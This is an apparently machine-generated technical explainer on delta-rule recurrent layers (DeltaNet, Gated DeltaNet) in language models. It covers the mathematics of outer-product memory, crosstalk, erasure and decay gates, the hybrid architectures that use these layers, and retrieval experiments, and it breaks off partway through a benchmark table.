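# Delta-rule recurrent layers as fast-weight associative memories

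## Fast weights, linear attention and memory stored in a matrix

DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet are layers for neural networks that process sequences, above all language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some of its layers transform each token's internal vector separately, and others carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the standard transformer architecture, softmax attention carries this information by keeping data on every past token and comparing the current token with all of them. A DeltaNet layer is recurrent, which means it passes a fixed amount of data from token to token, updates it at each step, and has no other access to past tokens. This data is a matrix of numbers called the state matrix, S. Each layer runs several copies of this mechanism in parallel, called heads, and each head has its own S.

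Researchers commonly describe S as an associative memory, a store that returns an item in response to a cue. For example, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) introduces the layers in Alibaba's models as a descendant of "fast-weight memory" that holds key-value associations in a matrix.

### How a matrix stores pairs

The layer computes three vectors from each token. The key k determines where the layer writes, the value v is what it writes, and the query q determines where it reads. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) compares keys to the index of a book, which helps a reader find a passage but contains none of its meaning, and values to the text on the pages. The query would then be the term the reader looks up.

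Let keys and queries be columns of d_k numbers and values columns of d_v numbers. The outer product v kᵀ is a matrix with d_v rows and d_k columns, whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. In the simplest scheme, to write a pair is to add its outer product to the state. After n tokens

S = v_1 k_1ᵀ + v_2 k_2ᵀ + … + v_n k_nᵀ

and reading means multiplying by a query, o = S q. Each k_iᵀ q is a single number, the dot product of a key with the query, so the readout comes apart into

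S q = (k_1ᵀ q) v_1 + (k_2ᵀ q) v_2 + … + (k_n ᵀ q) v_n.

Each stored value contributes to the output in proportion to how well its key matches the query. If the keys are orthonormal (each has length one and any two are at right angles), reading with k_1 gives v_1 a weight of 1 and every other value a weight of 0, so the memory returns v_1 exactly.

A state matrix that stores the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 2) under the key (0, 1) has rows (3, 0) and (1, 2). Multiplying it by either key returns the correct value. If the second key is instead (0.6, 0.8), it still has length one, but its dot product with the first key is 0.6. The state then has rows (3, 0) and (2.2, 1.6), and reading with the first key returns (3, 2.2), which is the correct value plus 0.6 times the other one. Reading with the second key returns (1.8, 2.6) instead of (0, 2). These unwanted contributions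 from other pairs are called crosstalk.

The matrix is large enough to store both values even though their keys overlap. With rows (3, −2.25) and (1, 1.75), it returns both values exactly, but plain addition doesn't produce those rows. The delta rule, from which DeltaNet takes its name, comes closer to them without reaching them by first subtracting what the matrix already returns for a key. The number of keys the matrix can store without interference is still limited, since a space of d_k dimensions has at most d_k mutually orthogonal directions.

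Overlap between keys can also be useful. As Gershman and colleagues point out, a memory that has to generalise to new inputs shouldn't require perfect matches, and a query that lies between two keys retrieves a blend of their values.

### From Kohonen to fast-weight programmers

Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, identify the scheme above with the correlation matrix memory that Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972. Similar proposals go back to the early 1960s. If the key and the value are the same pattern, the matrix completes a pattern from a part of it, which is the idea behind Hopfield networks. In all of this early work, the researcher supplied the patterns and a fixed rule for associating them.

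In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced a system of two networks. A "slow" network, whose weights stay fixed after training, reads the input and outputs changes to the weights of a "fast" network. The slow network learns to program the fast one by gradient descent. Christoph von der Malsburg had already proposed weights that change quickly in 1981, as had Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut in 1987, who gave two sets of weights different learning rates. But according to Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber's *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), no network before 1991 learned by gradient descent to compute such changes.

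One of Schmidhuber's update rules was the outer product, which reduces how many numbers the slow network has to output. To update a 128 by 128 matrix directly, the network would have to output 16,384 numbers at every step. With an outer product, it outputs two vectors of 128 numbers each. In a DeltaNet layer, the slow weights are the trained matrices that turn a token's vector into k, v and q, and the fast weights are the matrix S.

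Training determines which key-value pairs the network stores in the memory. No one specifies these pairs, and a key need not correspond to a word or to anything else a person would name.

### Linear attention is the same computation

Keys, values and queries are more familiar from softmax attention. There the layer lines up all keys so far as the columns of a matrix K_t and all values as the columns of V_t, and computes

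o_t = V_t softmax(K_tᵀ q_t).

The softmax function turns the list of match scores into positive weights that sum to one, and it exaggerates the differences between them. Schlag and colleagues ask what is left if one deletes it:

o_t = V_t (K_tᵀ q_t) = (V_t K_tᵀ) q_t

V_t K_tᵀ = v_1 k_1ᵀ + … + v_t k_tᵀ = S_t

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ, and o_t = S_t q_t

The last line is the outer-product fast-weight programmer. The key step is moving the brackets. Without the softmax, we can multiply values by keys before the query arrives, and the size of that product doesn't depend on how many tokens went into it.

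The linear transformers built by then, starting with Katharopoulos and colleagues in 2020, also passed keys and queries through a function φ with positive outputs and divided each readout by the sum of the match scores. The φ makes no essential difference, because φ(k) then serves as the key. The division needs an extra running sum of keys, which is why Schlag and colleagues state the equivalence "apart from normalisation". Irie and Gershman report that later models omit the division. The Qwen models instead scale every key and query to length one, so that reading with a pair's own key returns its value at full strength.

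The algebra wasn't entirely new in 2021 either. Irie and Gershman find the same derivation in a 2016 paper by Ba and colleagues, and trace its mathematical core to 1964 work on kernel machines. Schlag and colleagues added the observation that if linear attention is an additive matrix memory, it has the same limited capacity and no good way to revise a pair it has already stored. To fix this, they replaced the addition with the delta rule, producing DeltaNet.

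Gated DeltaNet, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a way to fade the whole memory. Its update is

S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The write strength β_t sets how far the stored value moves towards the new one, and the decay gate α_t, between 0 and 1, shrinks the old state. Everything that multiplies the old state, α_t(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ), is the transition matrix. Dropping the erasing term and setting both gates to 1 gives back linear attention. Some papers and most code store the transpose of S, with keys along the rows, which reverses the order of the products and changes nothing else.

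The production version in the Qwen models adds steps before and after this equation. A short convolution first mixes each token's key, value and query with those of the few tokens before it, so a token's key already contains some information from those earlier tokens. After the read, the layer normalises the size of S q, multiplies the result by a further gate and passes it through an output matrix before the rest of the network receives it.

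### One matrix against a growing list

A softmax-attention layer can't merge its keys and values in advance, so it stores one key and one value per past token in the KV cache. These entries stay separate and never change once written, whereas all the pairs are superimposed in the matrix S.

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the memory sizes using the layer dimensions of Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. At 32,000 tokens, one layer of ordinary multi-head attention needs a cache of 512 MiB, or 128 MiB if groups of heads share their keys and values. A Gated DeltaNet layer in their own model holds 30 matrices of 192 by 96 numbers, which take up 1.05 MiB at any length. After 32,000 tokens, each matrix has received about 32,000 writes, in a key space with room for 96 orthogonal directions.

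Keeping separate entries adds little without the softmax. Irie and Gershman observe that the three lines of algebra also work in reverse, so a layer that kept every key and value forever but read them linearly could compute nothing that the fixed matrix can't. With the tilted keys from the example, reading with the first key gives match scores of 1 and 0.6. Making the query ten times longer raises the scores to 10 and 6, which the softmax turns into weights of about 98% and 2%. In the matrix, the ratio stays at 1 to 0.6 however long the query is. Because a matrix memory can't sharpen its lookup at reading time as a softmax layer can, it depends on well-separated keys at writing time.

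Researchers test this with associative recall tasks, which list arbitrary pairs, say A 4, B 7, C 2, and later show B. The right answer is then 7. The multi-query version, MQAR, asks for several keys in one sequence. Schlag and colleagues used a synthetic retrieval task in 2021. Merrill and colleagues list recall and copying as known weak points of recurrent networks, because the state is bounded.

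### Where the layers are in use

Most developers hedge against this weakness by building hybrid models, usually with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Alibaba has used this ratio with Gated DeltaNet from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi models use a close relative called Kimi Delta Attention (Zhang, You and colleagues, *Kimi Linear*, 2025). Gated DeltaNet has one decay gate per head, while the Kimi version has a separate one for each feature channel, according to Sebastian Raschka, who publishes comparisons of model architectures. Layer counts for the newer models come from his *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* and *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*.

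| Model | Delta-rule layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 full |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 full |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 3 in every 4, Gated DeltaNet | 1 in every 4, sparse in the final model |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 3 in every 4, Gated DeltaNet | 1 in every 4, full |
| Kimi Linear | 20 Kimi Delta Attention | 7 full |
| Kimi K3 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 full |
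| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 sparse |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11 sparse |

Sparse attention reads only a selection of the cached tokens for each query. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, the limit is 2,048 positions. The attention layers are changing quickly, while the delta-rule layers have stayed the same. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that Alibaba published the weights of the newest release, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on December 4, 2026, and that the model combines linear and sparse attention. LMSYS describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture, so Qwen4's linear attention is very probably Gated DeltaNet again. Some hybrids don't use the delta rule. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, for example, pair attention with Mamba-2 layers,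 whose matrix state decays but has no way to erase specific associations.

Good benchmark results have driven the adoption, but they are weak evidence about memory. The Qwen Team trained three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model. The first used full attention in every layer. The second used Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers, and the third used attention restricted to a window of 128 tokens in those layers. Average scores over nine benchmarks were 49.9 for full attention, 51.2 for the windowed hybrid and 53.8 for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid. The team cautions that this comparison doesn't isolate the cause of each gain. The windowed layers have no long-lived store, yet their hybrid still beat full attention on average, so about a third of the Gated DeltaNet hybrid's improvement was available without one.

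### What "associative memory" might mean

The phrase can be read as describing only the algebra. The state of a linear-attention layer is a sum of outer products, and a readout is a sum of values weighted by how well their keys match the query. This is true for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training.

Any linear layer trained by gradient descent also has a key-value form, though few people would call it a lookup store. Gershman and colleagues recount a theorem by Irie and colleagues showing that the layer's weights equal their starting values plus a sum of outer products, with past training inputs as the keys and error signals as the values. If this form is enough to make a layer an associative memory, then nearly every neural network contains many of them.

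The more ambitious reading is that trained models use S as a lookup store. Suppose a prompt gives a phone number next to a name, and asks for the number two thousand tokens later. If this reading is right, some head wrote the number under a key tied to the name, the later query is close to that key, and removing that one write makes the answer fail. But Raschka, who also calls the state a "fast-weight memory", describes it as a running summary of the past, and a summary needn't work that way. The matrix might hold the topic, language and tone of the text, spread over thousands of writes that no query retrieves individually, while the attention layers retrieve the phone number. The update equation is the same in both cases, so deciding between them requires measuring what the states of trained models contain and how the output changes when those states are altered.

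## How one delta-rule step replaces a stored value

For the current token's key, a delta-rule step overwrites the stored value, as it is usually described. The layer looks up the old value, removes it and puts a new one in its place. The effect on any other key depends on how much that key overlaps with the current one. The "old value" that the layer removes may also be one that no token ever stored.

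### From a token to a key, a value and a query

The layer receives a vector x_t for token t. In the first layer of a model, x_t represents little more than the token itself. In later layers, it also contains what earlier layers have added about the context. For each head, trained matrices turn x_t into raw versions of the key, the value and the query. In the Qwen3.5-type models that *ArchSpace* (2026) describes, each key and each value has 128 numbers. The largest of these models has 16 key heads and 32 value heads per Gated DeltaNet layer, so two state matrices share each key and store different values under it.

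A short convolution follows, in which each channel (coordinate) has its own filter of four weights. The channel's new value is a weighted sum of its values at the current token and the three before it. The weights stay fixed after training.

The convolution matters because the two items in a pair are usually different tokens. Suppose a prompt lists A 4, B 7, C 2. To store the second pair, the layer must write a value for "7" under a key for "B". If the key and value both came from the current token alone, a first layer could only store 7 under 7. But if the key filters put their weight on the previous token and the value filters put theirs on the current one, the layer writes 7 under B when it reaches "7". If the query filters use the current token, a later "B" produces a query that matches this key, and the readout contains 7.

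The same filters apply at every token, so at "C" the layer has a key for "7" and a value for "C". Storing that pair is useless here, and the write strength can prevent it by being close to 1 at digits and close to 0 at letters.

*One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) likewise treats the convolution as part of how the layer constructs its pairs, but notes that the filter weights depend only on relative position, not on content. A fixed filter therefore can't adjust when a name comes sometimes one token before its number and sometimes three. The paper replaces the convolution with a small attention step over the same four tokens. Earlier layers can also combine information from neighbouring tokens. With any of these methods, a key in a trained model may describe a short phrase or something about the wider context instead of the token at which the layer writes it.

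After the convolution, each entry goes through SiLU, which multiplies a number by its own sigmoid (an S-shaped function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1). SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged, maps large negative ones to almost zero, and never goes below about −0.28. Most key entries are therefore positive or small, so unrelated keys tend to overlap. If the inputs to SiLU were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, two keys with many entries would have an average cosine of about 0.12, compared with 0 without SiLU. The values given to the memory to store also can't have strongly negative entries, although later matrices can reverse the sign.

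The layer then divides keys and queries, but not values, by their lengths. Keys now differ only in direction, so a key's length can no longer mark a token as important.

The memory depends on keys and queries only through their dot products with one another. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, prove that rotating all keys and queries together leaves the readouts of a DeltaNet or Gated DeltaNet recurrence unchanged. A single coordinate of a key therefore has no meaning of its own inside the memory, though it does earlier in the layer, where each channel has its own convolution filter. Because of these filters, when Nazari and Rusch shortened the keys of trained models, they had to remove existing channels and couldn't first rotate the keys and then drop the least used directions.

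The last ingredient is the write strength,

β_t = sigmoid(w_βᵀ x_t),

where w_β is a trained vector, one for each head. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, compute β_t and the decay gate α_t directly from x_t without a convolution. A key can therefore describe four tokens while β_t depends only on the vector of the current one, though above the first layer, as Schlag and colleagues note, that vector already includes context. Nothing in the formula involves S. The layer decides how much to overwrite without any information about what the matrix holds.

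### Erasing and writing in one update

With α set to 1, so that nothing fades, the update has three steps:

v_old = S_{t−1} k_t

r_t = v_t − v_old

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t r_t k_tᵀ

The layer first uses the new key to read the old value, v_old, from memory. It then computes the residual r_t, which *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes as the part of the value that the memory has not yet stored. Finally, it adds the outer product of the residual and the key to the memory, scaled by the write strength. Gated DeltaNet applies the decay before these steps, so it reads v_old from α_t S_{t−1}.

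Substituting the first two steps into the third gives the form that shows the erasure:

S_t = S_{t−1} − β_t (S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ + β_t v_t k_tᵀ = S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The middle term removes a fraction β_t of what the memory returned for k_t, and the last term writes the same fraction of the new value. Each row of S holds one coordinate of the values. Nazari and Rusch point out that every row goes through the same transition. A write therefore never mixes one value coordinate with another.

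To find what the memory now returns for the same key, multiply the new state by k_t. The key has length one, so k_tᵀ k_t = 1, and

S_t k_t = v_old + β_t (v_t − v_old) = (1 − β_t) v_old + β_t v_t.

At β_t = 0, the matrix does not change. At β_t = 0.25, the readout moves a quarter of the way to the new value, and at β_t = 1 it equals the new value, whatever the matrix contained before.

This result assumes a key of length 1. In general, the fraction replaced is β_t times the key's squared length. Schlag and colleagues originally divided each key's nonnegative entries by their sum. Such a key has a squared length of 1 only if a single entry is nonzero. If it has 64 equal entries, its squared length is 1/64, so even a full-strength write replaces less than 2% of the old readout.

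Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, normalised keys to length one. In their 340-million-parameter models, this change alone lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) on Wikipedia from 31.1 to 28.0. Accuracy at extracting key-value pairs from documents rose from 6.2% to 13.1%. The function applied before normalisation mattered much less. Perplexity was 28.0 with Schlag and colleagues' function, 28.2 with SiLU and 28.8 with a function that sets negative entries to zero. Better control over replacement is a likely reason for the large gain from normalisation, though the experiment doesn't separate it from effects on training stability.

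### The same update as a step of gradient descent

One can also start from the error the memory makes on the current pair,

L(S) = ½‖S k_t − v_t‖²,

and ask how to change S to reduce it. Changing the entry in row i and column j affects only the i-th entry of S k_t, in proportion to the j-th entry of k_t. The derivative is therefore the i-th entry of the error S k_t − v_t times the j-th entry of the key. Collected into a matrix, these derivatives form (S k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ. A gradient step of size β_t from S_{t−1} gives

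S_t = S_{t−1} − β_t (S_{t−1} k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ,

which is the delta rule again. The write strength is thus a learning rate, and the layer performs one small step of training for each token it processes, including after the model's own training has ended. Widrow and Hoff published this learning rule in 1960, and it is common in signal processing under the name "least mean squares". According to *DeltaNet-PC* (2026), with keys of length one it coincides with the normalised variant, which divides each step by the squared length of the input.

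The additive rule of linear attention is also a gradient step, but on a different loss, which Yang and colleagues give as the negative dot product between S k_t and v_t. The gradient of that loss is −v_t k_tᵀ, which doesn't depend on S, so the additive rule makes the same update even if the memory already returns the right value. If a text repeats one key-value pair five times, an additive memory returns five times the value, while a delta-rule memory with β = 1 returns the value itself, because the residual is zero from the second write on.

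The delta rule's loss contains only the current pair, so it doesn't penalise damage to earlier ones. The Mesa layer of von Oswald and colleagues instead minimises the error summed over all pairs so far. For the two tilted keys in the introductory example, the minimum of that sum is zero because some matrix returns both values exactly, but one delta step per pair doesn't find it.

### Reading the result

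After the write, the layer computes o_t = S_t q_t, so a token's query can retrieve the value that the same token just stored. Three more operations follow.

The first, RMSNorm, divides the readout by the root mean square of its entries and applies a trained scale to each channel. Later layers therefore can't use a small readout to detect that nothing in the memory matched, though a lookup store might be expected to provide that information. Suppose the matrix holds a single pair, with key k and value v. A query whose dot product with k is 0.9 returns 0.9 v, and one whose dot product is 0.1 returns 0.1 v. After normalisation the two results are practically identical.

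RMSNorm brings readouts to the same scale whether the query matches a freshly stored key or is unrelated to anything stored. Without it, their sizes would differ considerably. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (Liu and Gu, 2026) estimates typical magnitudes by treating the entries of S and q as independent, which amounts to assuming an unrelated query. If value entries are of order 1, readout entries are then of order 1/√d, or about 0.09 for keys of dimension d = 128. A query equal to a freshly stored key would return entries of order 1.

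Next, the layer multiplies each channel by a gate computed from the current token's vector, x_t. The original Gated DeltaNet used SiLU for this gate. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* uses a sigmoid instead, which can't exceed 1, and reports consistent improvements. A gate near zero lets the network ignore a readout, but because the gate doesn't depend on the readout, it can only reflect whether the memory is usually useful for that kind of token.

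Finally, an output matrix combines the heads and maps the result back to the width of the model's internal vectors. A stored value affects the rest of the model through this step. Interpreting the 128 numbers that a head writes, for example as a word or a phone number, therefore requires accounting for the scaling, the gate and this matrix, as well as what later layers do with the sum.

### Two overlapping keys

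The example from the introduction shows how a write affects other pairs. The keys are k_1 = (1, 0) and k_2 = (0.6, 0.8), and their dot product is 0.6. The memory starts empty, and both writes use β = 1 without decay.

The first write gives S = v_1 k_1ᵀ. Before the second, the layer reads the memory with k_2 and gets 0.6 v_1. It treats this as the old value, although no token has written anything under k_2. What it found is crosstalk from the first pair. The residual is v_2 − 0.6 v_1, and the new state is

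S = v_1 k_1ᵀ + (v_2 − 0.6 v_1) k_2ᵀ.

Reading with k_2 gives 0.6 v_1 + v_2 − 0.6 v_1 = v_2, which is exact. Reading with k_1 gives v_1 + 0.6(v_2 − 0.6 v_1) = 0.64 v_1 + 0.6 v_2. With the values used earlier, v_1 = (3, 1) and v_2 = (0, 2), the two rules compare as follows.

| Query | Correct value | Additive rule | Delta rule, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k_1 | v_1 = (3, 1) | v_1 + 0.6 v_2 = (3, 2.2) | 0.64 v_1 + 0.6 v_2 = (1.92, 1.84) |
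| k_2 | v_2 = (0, 2) | 0.6 v_1 + v_2 = (1.8, 2.6) | v_2 = (0, 2) |

The delta rule removes the error at the newer key, k_2, entirely. At the older key, k_1, its readout is a distance of 1.37 from v_1, slightly worse than the 1.2 from plain addition. Both rules add 0.6 v_2 to that readout, but the delta rule also subtracts 0.36 v_1, because removing the crosstalk at k_2 removes part of the first pair. The delta rule's total error over the two keys is still much smaller, since the additive rule's error at k_2 is 1.90.

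The order of writes also matters. Writing the second pair first would have made retrieval exact at k_1 and inexact at k_2, whereas the additive state is the same in either order. The delta rule therefore favours recent pairs even without decay. A second pass through both pairs would reduce the remaining error at k_1 to 36% of its size, and further passes would approach the matrix that returns both values exactly. But a language model reads its input once, so this happens only if the text repeats the pairs.

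For any other key k′, the general formula is

S_t k′ = S_{t−1} k′ + β_t (k_tᵀ k′) r_t.

The disturbance is proportional to the write strength, to the overlap between the keys, and to the residual r_t. It is zero if the memory already returned the right value, because then r_t is zero. It is also zero for keys orthogonal to k_t, which Schlag and colleagues present as the main advantage over a gated rule that Peng and colleagues proposed at about the same time. That rule multiplies the whole matrix by 1 − β before adding β v kᵀ, so updating one of two orthogonal keys also shrinks the value stored under the other.

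Between these cases, a write partly updates the old pair and partly adds a new one. If two keys have a dot product of c and the second write uses β = 1, reading with the first key returns (1 − c²) v_1 + c v_2. With c = 0.12, the read returns 98.6% of v_1 plus 12% of v_2, so the memory effectively holds both pairs. With c = 0.9, it returns 19% of v_1 plus 90% of v_2, so the second write has effectively replaced the first. If a trained model gives "Anna's phone number" and "Anna's address" keys that similar, storing the address erases most of the phone number.

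*Integral DeltaNet* (2026) gives a similar example with three successive key-value pairs, in which the keys are two-dimensional and the values stand for yes or no. Under linear attention, the initial "no" dominates the readouts for the two later "yes" keys, so both are wrong. The paper uses the example to argue that updates that reduce such collisions can also make the memory forget earlier associations that later queries need. The errors depend on keys chosen to produce them, as the paper acknowledges, but the formula above shows that the conflict arises whenever keys overlap and values differ.

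### What β does along the key

Multiplying S by I − βkkᵀ scales its output for k by 1 − β and doesn't change its output for any vector at right angles to k. The matrix I − βkkᵀ has one eigenvalue of 1 − β, along k, and d_k − 1 eigenvalues of 1. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it doesn't turn.) If keys have 128 dimensions, each write changes the output of S along one direction and preserves it along the other 127.

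For β between 0 and 1, each write erases only part of the old value. After n writes to the same key with the same β, (1 − β)ⁿ of the original readout remains. At β = 0.5, three writes reduce it to 12.5%. At β = 0.1, getting below 10% takes 22 writes. With a small write strength β, the stored value is therefore a moving average of the values that recent tokens wrote to that key.

At β = 1 the eigenvalue is zero, and the matrix becomes a projection that removes everything stored along the key. If two states differ only in what they return for k, one such write makes them identical, and no later computation on S can recover the difference. A sigmoid never reaches 1, so layers that compute β with one, such as Qwen's, always keep some of the old readout, though the amount can be negligible.

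One number controls both how strongly the layer erases the old value and how strongly it writes the new one, so the layer can't erase strongly and write weakly unless the new value is close to zero. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) removes this restriction with separate gates for erasing and writing.

If β lies between 1 and 2, the eigenvalue is negative. At β = 1.5 the new readout is −0.5 v_old + 1.5 v_t, so the old value remains at half strength with its sign reversed, and the new value is too large. In gradient descent terms, the step overshoots the minimum. At β = 2 the old component keeps its full size and only changes sign. Above 2 it grows with every write, so the memory becomes unstable.

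Irie and Gershman describe a range of 0 to 2, obtained by doubling the sigmoid, as the typical choice for DeltaNet, although overshooting has no obvious use for storing values. The reason is that sign changes let the layer compute things that erasing and writing alone don't. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) finds that the wider range improves Gated DeltaNet's accuracy at tracking permutations. In a layer with this range, some updates are better understood as operations on the state than as replacements of a value.

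### The retrieval experiments of Schlag and colleagues

Schlag and colleagues tested storage and replacement separately, in two associative recall tasks with random key-value pairs. Each task has a single query at the end, so the network has to store the pairs without any information about which one it will need. Each step presents a key and its value together, so the network doesn't have to combine neighbouring tokens. The value vectors are fixed and orthogonal, while the network learns the key vectors. The loss is the squared distance between the readout and the correct value.

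The first task uses each key once. Schlag and colleagues varied the number of stored pairs from 20 to 600 in steps of 20, and trained each model until its loss fell below 0.001 or stopped improving for 1,000 steps. The linear memories all used the additive rule but applied different functions to the keys, which start with 64 numbers. The simplest function keeps that length, and errors began to appear at about 60 stored pairs. A second function, DPFP, lengthens the keys to 128, 256 or 384 numbers by multiplying pairs of entries. In each version, errors appeared as the number of stored pairs approached the new length. A third method, which approximates softmax attention with random features, never reached zero loss. Softmax attention did best, although it had trouble converging fully with more than 500 keys.

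A 64-dimensional memory can hold at most 64 orthogonal keys, so a limit near 60 suggests that training had spread the keys almost as far apart as possible. No keys were repeated, so no stored values needed replacing, and the result concerns only the capacity of additive storage.

The second task tests replacement with 40 pairs drawn with repetition from 20 keys and 20 values. A key comes up twice on average, and the correct answer is the value it received last. Keys have 128 numbers after DPFP, far more than 20 keys need, so lack of room can't explain a failure. Schlag and colleagues compared the delta rule with the additive rule and with two versions of an update rule from their own earlier work. The delta rule reached the lowest loss, and the additive rule failed. They show these results as learning curves and report no accuracy figures. In a follow-up with 20 to 200 unique keys, the delta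 rule had the lowest final loss at every size.

No amount of training could have prevented the additive rule's failure, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If a sequence assigns 4 and later 7 to the same key, the additive state is the same as if 7 had come first, so no query can recover which value came last. The experiment shows that a network can learn by gradient descent to use the delta rule for replacement when the task requires replacement and supplies the key-value pairs directly. It doesn't test whether text prediction leads a network to do the same.

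Schlag and colleagues also trained small language models on Wikipedia articles. At 90 million parameters, the delta rule lowered test perplexity from 33.0 to 31.5, compared with 29.6 for a standard transformer. These models processed longer text than their keys could accommodate without interference, but the delta rule also helped in a version with enough room. Schlag and colleagues suggest that language modelling may not need exact retrieval as much as the synthetic task does.

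The difference was far larger when the models carried their state from one stretch of text to the next without resetting it. The additive model's perplexity rose above 260, while the delta-rule model reached 29.4. The additive model divided its readouts by the sum of the match scores, so each readout was an average over everything since the start, and recent text counted for less and less. The delta rule erases old values, which keeps recent text prominent. That alone could account for much of the gain, whether or not the model ever retrieved an individual pair.

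## How gates make stored information fade

In DeltaNet, a write erases only along the current key, so a stored pair stays at full strength until a later key overlaps with its key, even if the text has changed subject. Gated DeltaNet adds a decay gate α_t that shrinks the whole matrix before each write. How long a pair lasts then depends largely on the values of α_t, which the network computes from the text. In trained models, these values differ greatly between heads and between training tasks.

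### The gate and its half-life

For each head and token, the layer computes the logarithm of the gate. Yang and colleagues took the form from Mamba-2, and *Gated DeltaNet-2* writes it out. For a single gate per head it is

log α_t = −exp(a) · softplus(w_αᵀ x_t + δ)

where x_t is the token's vector, w_α is a trained vector, and a and δ are trained numbers, all specific to the head. The function softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) is always positive, so the logarithm of α_t is always negative and α_t lies between 0 and 1. If a is 0, the formula reduces to α_t = 1/(1 + e^z), with z standing for the number inside the softplus. At z = 0 the state loses half its size in one step, and at z = −6.9 it loses a thousandth.

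For strongly negative z, softplus(z) is close to e^z, so lowering z by 2.3 makes the decay ten times slower. A modest change in the trained weights can therefore lengthen the memory from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

By token t, the gates have multiplied what the matrix held after token i by α_{i+1} α_{i+2} … α_t. If α is constant, the half-life in tokens is the n for which αⁿ = 1/2, or n = log(1/2)/log α. For α = 0.999, that is 0.6931/0.0010005, or about 693 tokens.

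| α | Half-life in tokens | Left after 1,000 tokens | Left after 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.004% | practically nothing |
| 0.999 | 693 | 37% | 0.03% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.99999 | 69,314 | 99% | 92% |

Real gates vary from token to token, and a few low values can cause most of the fading. One token with α = 0.01 fades the state as much as 4,600 tokens with α = 0.999. Yang and colleagues intend values near 0 to clear the memory when the context changes, and values near 1 to leave the plain delta rule in effect.

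Useful gates lie so close to 1 that rounding can remove their effect. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, 0.999 rounds to 1, so a half-life of 693 tokens would become infinite. *Gated DeltaNet-2* computes the logarithms of its gates in 32-bit precision to keep their running sum accurate.

### Decay compared with erasure

Since α_t is a single number, we can move all the gates to the front of the product of transition matrices:

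(α_{i+1} … α_t) · (I − β_{i+1} k_{i+1} k_{i+1}ᵀ) … (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)

The scalar in front shrinks everything the head has stored by the same proportion, while the matrices after it remove content only along the keys of later tokens.

The two overlapping keys from earlier, k_1 = (1, 0) and k_2 = (0.6, 0.8), show the difference. After both delta-rule writes, the memory returned (1.92, 1.84) for k_1 and (0, 2) for k_2. A decay of α = 0.5 halves both readouts, to (0.96, 0.92) and (0, 1). If the layer instead erases at k_2, with β = 0.5 and a new value of zero, the readout for k_2 also falls to (0, 1), but k_1's falls only to (1.92, 1.24).

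Decay shortens a readout without changing its direction, and the layer then normalises the length. If the matrix held one pair and received no further writes, the layer's output for that pair's key would be practically the same three half-lives later. The pair becomes hard to read only when newer content outweighs it, so its half-life describes how quickly it weakens relative to later writes. This can happen early, because a pair at 10% of its original strength contributes less to its own readout than the crosstalk from one new pair of equal original size whose key has a cosine of 0.12 with the query, the average overlap estimated earlier for unrelated keys.

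Decay also changes what a write does at its own key. Multiplying the new state by k_t gives

S_t k_t = (1 − β_t) α_t S_{t−1} k_t + β_t v_t.

At β_t = 1, the new value replaces the old one exactly, whatever α_t is. When α_t and β_t are both below 1, the weights on the old and new values add up to less than 1. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, writing a value that the memory already returns perfectly reduces its readout to 95%, and with repeated writes the readout settles at about 91%. If a pair has faded to a tenth of its strength, one such write brings it back to more than half. Reading a pair doesn't restore it, because reading doesn't change S.

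Mamba-2 has a gate but no erase term, so its readout after a write is α_t S_{t−1} k_t plus the new value. It can remove the old value only by bringing α_t close to 0, which also removes everything else in the head. Gated DeltaNet can replace one value and fade the rest at separate rates. However, *Linear Attention Architectures* points out that state-wide decay makes Gated DeltaNet less selective than DeltaNet.

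### What the gate gains and costs on needle tests

Yang and colleagues compared the three update rules on tasks from RULER, a benchmark for long inputs. In each task, the model must recall the value from one key-value pair, the needle, hidden in a long text. All models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,000. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Needle and surrounding text | Length | DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
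|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-key in repeated synthetic text | 1K | 97.4 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| | 2K | 96.8 | 98.8 | 88.4 |
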